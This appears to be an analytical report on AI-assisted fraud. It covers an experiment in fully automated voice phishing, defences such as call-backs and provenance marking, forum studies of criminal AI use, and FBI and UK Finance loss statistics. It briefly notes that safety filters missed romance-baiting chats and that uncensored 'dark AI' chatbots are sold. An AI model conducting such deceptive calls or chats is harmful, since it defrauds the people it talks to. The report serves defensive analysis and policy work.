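Telephone fraud has always needed a person to talk to each victim. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested a system that automates voice phishing, or "vishing", using speech recognition, an LLM and a synthetic stock voice. The system phoned 240 participants, who played employees of an invented company and held both public and secret information, and tried to get the secrets.

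The calls succeeded with 52% of participants. The rate was 77% among those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. About two-thirds found the conversation realistic. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

The secrets were made up, so participants had nothing to lose by giving them away, and real success rates would surely be much lower. But even if real victims gave in a hundred times less often and calls cost the same, each success would cost roughly $50 to $116, which is still little compared with the contents of a bank account. The experiment shows that by 2024 software could carry the conversation, which accounted for most of the cost in the earlier phishing example. It did not cover the further work of turning a disclosed secret into money.

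### Authentication

The report expected synthetic speech to become indistinguishable from real speech unless there were "specially designed authentication measures". One such measure is provenance marking, in which the company that generates a voice adds an inaudible signal that software at the other end can detect. Barrington and colleagues note that unless every voice generator does this, scammers will move to one that doesn't. Forensic software can look for traces of synthesis in unmarked audio, but mostly after a call rather than during it. Cloned voices can also fool the voice recognition that banks use.

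A call-back is much simpler. The recipient of the request hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number they already have. This works however good the clone is, as long as the fraudster does not control that phone. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters after the money had gone. The same check before the first transfer would probably have stopped it. The one-hour deadline in the 2019 case left little time for any check. None of the experiments above tested call-backs, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and on what went wrong in frauds like these.

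Family passwords work on the same principle but are harder to use. The family has to choose a word in advance, keep it off the internet and remember to ask for it during an apparent emergency, while a company can forbid large payments without a call-back. According to the report, defences spread when they need little new coordination. By that test, call-backs should spread more easily than provenance marking, because a firm can adopt them on its own.

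Training people to recognize AI voices seems less useful than warning them about the scam itself. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not help them tell these from human ones. Warnings did help in the automated calls, though they did not protect everyone. The share of participants who gave up the secret fell from 77% to 33% among those warned most strongly.

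Call-backs and passwords do little against romance-baiting, because the victim has never known the person being imitated, and often no such person exists. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, the filters flagged none of them, probably because most of the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat.

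## Did fraud expand as forecast?

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let more people attempt fraud, let them attempt it more often, and make less valuable victims worth targeting. Crime statistics test this only indirectly because they mostly record frauds that succeeded and were reported. They leave out fraudulent emails that spam filters caught and losses that victims were too embarrassed to report.

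### More attackers?

Nobody keeps a count of fraudsters. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched underground cybercrime forums for discussions of AI to see who was adopting it. They collected 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. AI had been adopted mainly in activities that already depended on high volume and thin margins, such as filling websites with junk text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and some kinds of romance scam. Beginners were curious about "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but they mostly asked for free access. The researchers found no significant evidence that these products had helped newcomers learn cybercrime skills or build working tools.

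Much of that evidence is about programming, which fraudsters hardly need. On voice cloning and deepfakes, forum users mainly shared news stories, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data offers little insight into professional fraud. By contrast, Gressel and colleagues found through interviews that romance-baiting gangs used ChatGPT every day. Both findings make sense if the main adopters of AI are established gangs that equip their staff with it. In that case, AI has made existing attackers more productive, but there is much less support for the forecast that it would bring in new ones.

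AI companies and security vendors also publish reports on criminal misuse, but outsiders generally cannot inspect the data, and Hughes and colleagues point out that vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. An AI company also sees only what happens on its own service, so its reports would miss a gang running an open model on the gang's own computers. Some of the best-known cases do not involve deception. In the Anthropic report that Hughes and colleagues discuss, spies used a coding assistant to run existing hacking tools on a larger scale. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), which is fairly restrained for a vendor's report, finds that criminals use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, but have not embraced fully autonomous hacking as expected.

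The forecast about attackers who do not speak the victim's language is harder to check. Some romance-baiting gangs have used ChatGPT to communicate with victims whose language they do not speak. But Hughes and colleagues find that shared language still heavily shapes cybercrime markets, and only speculate that better translation could open up new groups of victims. A proper test would compare the growth of phishing in languages such as Finnish and English before and after late 2022, but there is no good data series for this. National loss figures do not record the language of a scam, and those from Britain, Ireland and the United States would be little help even if they did, because a language barrier never gave English speakers much protection.

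### More attacks?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Phishing complaints to IC3 rose twelvefold before ChatGPT was released, from 26,379 in 2018 to 323,972 in 2021, according to the FBI's *2021 Internet Crime Report*. They had fallen to 191,561 by 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

The losses reported in these complaints rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $215.8 million in 2025, even as the number of complaints fell. The average loss per complaint rose from about $60 to more than $1,100. Attackers may have switched to tailored messages, causing fewer but costlier incidents. It is also possible that people stopped reporting phishing that did not fool them, or that IC3 staff began to classify complaints differently. The FBI does not separate spear phishing from bulk phishing, so its figures cannot show whether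 spear phishing's share has grown.

The FBI category closest to spear phishing is business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a work email account to divert a payment. Complaints rose by 24% between 2021 and 2025, and losses rose by 27% to $3.05 billion. Total losses reported to the FBI tripled over the same period, so business email compromise's share of them fell from about 35% to 15%. That fall is hard to reconcile with a boom in tailored attacks on companies.

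Attempted fraud may have grown much faster than successful fraud. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, contributed figures from nine British financial institutions to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. In 2025 scam attempts rose by 62% and phishing attempts by 140%, while confirmed cases in which a victim was tricked into making a payment rose by only 7%. Better detection could explain part of the increase in attempts, but if most of it is real, British defences stopped many of the additional attempts.

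*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts that people had posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask the recipient to reply, such as a message apparently meant for someone else. The timing is roughly consistent with the use of AI chatbots. More than 95% of the scams in the collection resembled others in content but not in sentence structure. A chatbot asked to rephrase a script would produce this pattern, but so would people rewording it by hand. The researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones or quantify AI's influence.

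Estimates of the share of malicious email written by AI are unreliable because they depend on software that has to guess from the text. They also measure the adoption of AI more than growth in fraud. If a gang replaced its old template with one from ChatGPT, the AI-written share of its emails would rise from zero to 100% even if it sent the same number as before.

### Less valuable targets?

If AI made it profitable to attack people with less to steal, we would expect more victims and a smaller average loss. We can check this for Britain because UK Finance publishes the number of cases and the total losses for each type of fraud. The averages below are total losses divided by the number of cases.

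| Type of fraud | Cases, 2021 | Cases, 2025 | Average loss, 2021 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a company's boss | 461 | 197 | £27,500 | £28,400 |
| Redirecting an invoice | 4,330 | 2,305 | £13,100 | £17,900 |
| Posing as bank or police | 29,406 | 6,016 | £4,700 | £9,200 |
| Investment scam | 12,074 | 14,893 | £14,200 | £14,900 |
| Romance scam | 3,270 | 6,335 | £9,400 | £6,200 |
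| Online purchases with stolen card details | 2.43 million | 3.20 million | £170 | £132 |

The first three rows cover frauds in which the criminal impersonates someone the victim has reason to trust. Convincing emails and cloned voices should help most with these frauds. Cases fell by between 47% and 80%, and the average loss did not fall in any of the three categories. The forecast implied the opposite, at least for frauds that resulted in a payment.

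Romance scams and card fraud both fit the forecast. The number of romance scam victims nearly doubled, while the average loss fell by about a third. In card fraud, UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly talk people into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect online purchases, which is social engineering aimed at anyone with a bank card. Both trends began before ChatGPT, though. Romance scams have increased every year since comparable figures began in 2020. The average loss in card fraud had already dropped from £300 in 2016 to about £170 in 2021, and UK Finance attributes lower losses per case to the passcodes and other checks.

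The evidence on smaller firms is limited. British businesses reported 9,407 cases of being tricked into a payment in 2020 and 7,504 in 2025, while cases among individuals rose from about 145,000 to 241,000. UK Finance does not break down the business figure by company size, so attacks could have shifted from large companies to small ones without showing up in it.

In the United States, people aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than the year before, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. These are ordinary people rather than executives, but many retired people have savings and own their homes, so they were worth a fraudster's time long before AI.

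### The FBI's first count of AI

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364, about 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints it received, with losses of $893 million, about 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total.

The label means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Victims who did not realise that software wrote the messages will not mention it, so the count may be far too low. The breakdown by type of crime, which covers about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints, is consistent with such an undercount. AI came up in 6% of investment fraud complaints but in only about 0.5% of those about business email compromise and 0.4% of those about phishing. Writing emails is about the easiest way for a fraudster to use a chatbot, and the one a victim is least likely to notice.

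The count may also include losses in which AI played little part. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. By the FBI's definition, someone who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" would presumably count even if the scam used no AI. The FBI argues that the gap between this $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had not used AI.

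Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not measure how much money victims lost because of AI. If every romance scammer used a chatbot and it raised their takings by 10%, AI would be involved in all of the losses but responsible for about 9% of them.

Reported losses from cloned voices are small so far. The FBI's section on AI lists just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. Victims may not know that the voice was cloned, but they know that someone imitated their relative.

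### Before and after ChatGPT

Another test is whether losses grew faster once good chatbots were widely available. The American figures in this table come from the two FBI reports and, for 2022, from Security Management's *U.S. Internet Crime Complaint Losses Reach Highest Point in Five Years*. The last column covers only payments that victims were tricked into making, while the British total also includes frauds such as the use of stolen cards.

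| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | British fraud losses | Of which victims were tricked into paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | £1,205 million | £421 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | £1,314 million | £583 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | £1,212 million | £485 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | £1,168 million | £460 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | £1,228 million | £484 million |
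| 2025 | $20.9 billion | £1,280 million | £576 million |

American losses were $3.5 billion in 2019. They roughly tripled by 2022, growing about 43% a year, and then doubled by 2025, growing about 27% a year. Percentage growth therefore slowed after ChatGPT's release, though the dollar increase was larger in the second period, at $10.6 billion against $6.8 billion. This is evidence against an explosion of AI fraud, but much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because growth might have slowed further without AI, and the earlier period includes the pandemic, when much work and shopping moved online.

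Cryptocurrency explains a large part of both increases. KSL's *FBI says $10B lost to online fraud in 2022* (2023) reported that the FBI attributed the jump from 2021 to 2022 to a near-tripling of cryptocurrency investment fraud. SC Magazine's *Three takeaways from the FBI's 2022 Internet Crime Report* put losses to this fraud at $2.57 billion in 2022. By 2025 they had reached $7.2 billion, a rise that makes up about 44% of the increase in total American losses since 2022. Criminals can disperse cryptocurrency within minutes, which makes the money much harder to recover than a bank transfer.

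The FBI attributes most of these scams to Southeast Asian gangs that use forced labour, and such gangs also use chatbots. Cryptocurrency, forced labour and AI therefore spread through the same business in the same years, so annual totals do not show the effect of each.

British losses followed a different course, peaking in 2021, falling for two years and then rising again. In 2025 they were still nearly 3% below the peak, even without adjusting for inflation. Criminals targeting Britain could use the same AI tools as those targeting the United States, so something else must explain much of the difference. Part of it may come from how the figures are collected. UK Finance gets its data from banks, while the FBI relies on complaints from victims, and more victims may file them as they hear about the service.

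Payment rules probably matter too. British banks check the name a customer types against the name on the receiving account and show warnings before a transfer. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse most victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. *Fraud victims get £243 million back*, published by the PSR, which introduced the reimbursement rules, reports a drop in the types of fraud they cover. UK Finance, which also counts international payments and claims too large for the scheme, recorded a 19% rise in 2025 in losses from payments that victims were tricked into making. Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rules don't cover.

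These checks work much better against impersonation than against fake investments. Someone who thinks they are paying their solicitor may stop when the name on the account is wrong, but someone who believes in an investment wants to pay that account and will often click through the warning. Combined losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, and each of the four reached a record.

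Ireland had a similar year. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (September 2026) reports that the number of fraudulent transactions rose only marginally, so the average fraud involved a larger sum. This does not fit the forecast of many more attacks on less lucrative targets, but it could fit the forecast that attacks would become more effective.

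### Is writing the bottleneck?

One reason to think AI has done little to expand fraud is that, as Hughes and colleagues argue, writing and coding rarely held cybercriminals back, because most already used ready-made scripts, templates and websites. The harder part is what the researchers call the "boring" work of administration, handling customers and cashing out (turning stolen access into spendable money). On the forums they studied, they found no market for AI services that automate this work, and hardly any discussion of it. They would have expected guides and sellers to appear by now if such tools were useful. One forum user guessed that of 5,000 people who tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because the company behind it had paid for advertising and fake followers.

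The British figures support this view better than the forum posts do. Between 2021 and 2025, AI got much better at writing emails and imitating voices, but losses to fraudsters posing as banks or police fell by 60%. Banks had made it harder for criminals to get through the payment step, and more convincing messages did not make up for that.

However, the criminals best placed to use AI are also those we know least about. Professional gangs do not discuss their methods on hobbyist forums, and their victims cannot recognise AI-written text. AI can also weaken some defences. Filters often check for known wording, and despite its headline, the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* lists hiding such patterns among the most successful criminal uses of AI.

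The bottleneck argument is also weaker for some frauds than for others. "Handling customers" in a romance or investment scam largely means chatting with victims for weeks, which language models do well. If AI were easing that bottleneck, we would expect scams that rely on long conversations to grow much more than those that rely on a single convincing message. That is roughly what happened in Britain, where romance scam cases rose by 22% in 2025 and investment scam cases by 26%. But weaker payment checks on these scams would produce the same pattern, and UK Finance attributes the growth in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and posts on social media.

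Both the forum study and the annual loss figures stop at the end of 2025, so they miss the much stronger models of 2026. Investment and romance scams also take a long time to discover. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, sometimes years after the first message, so many of the cases it logged in 2025 probably began well before then.
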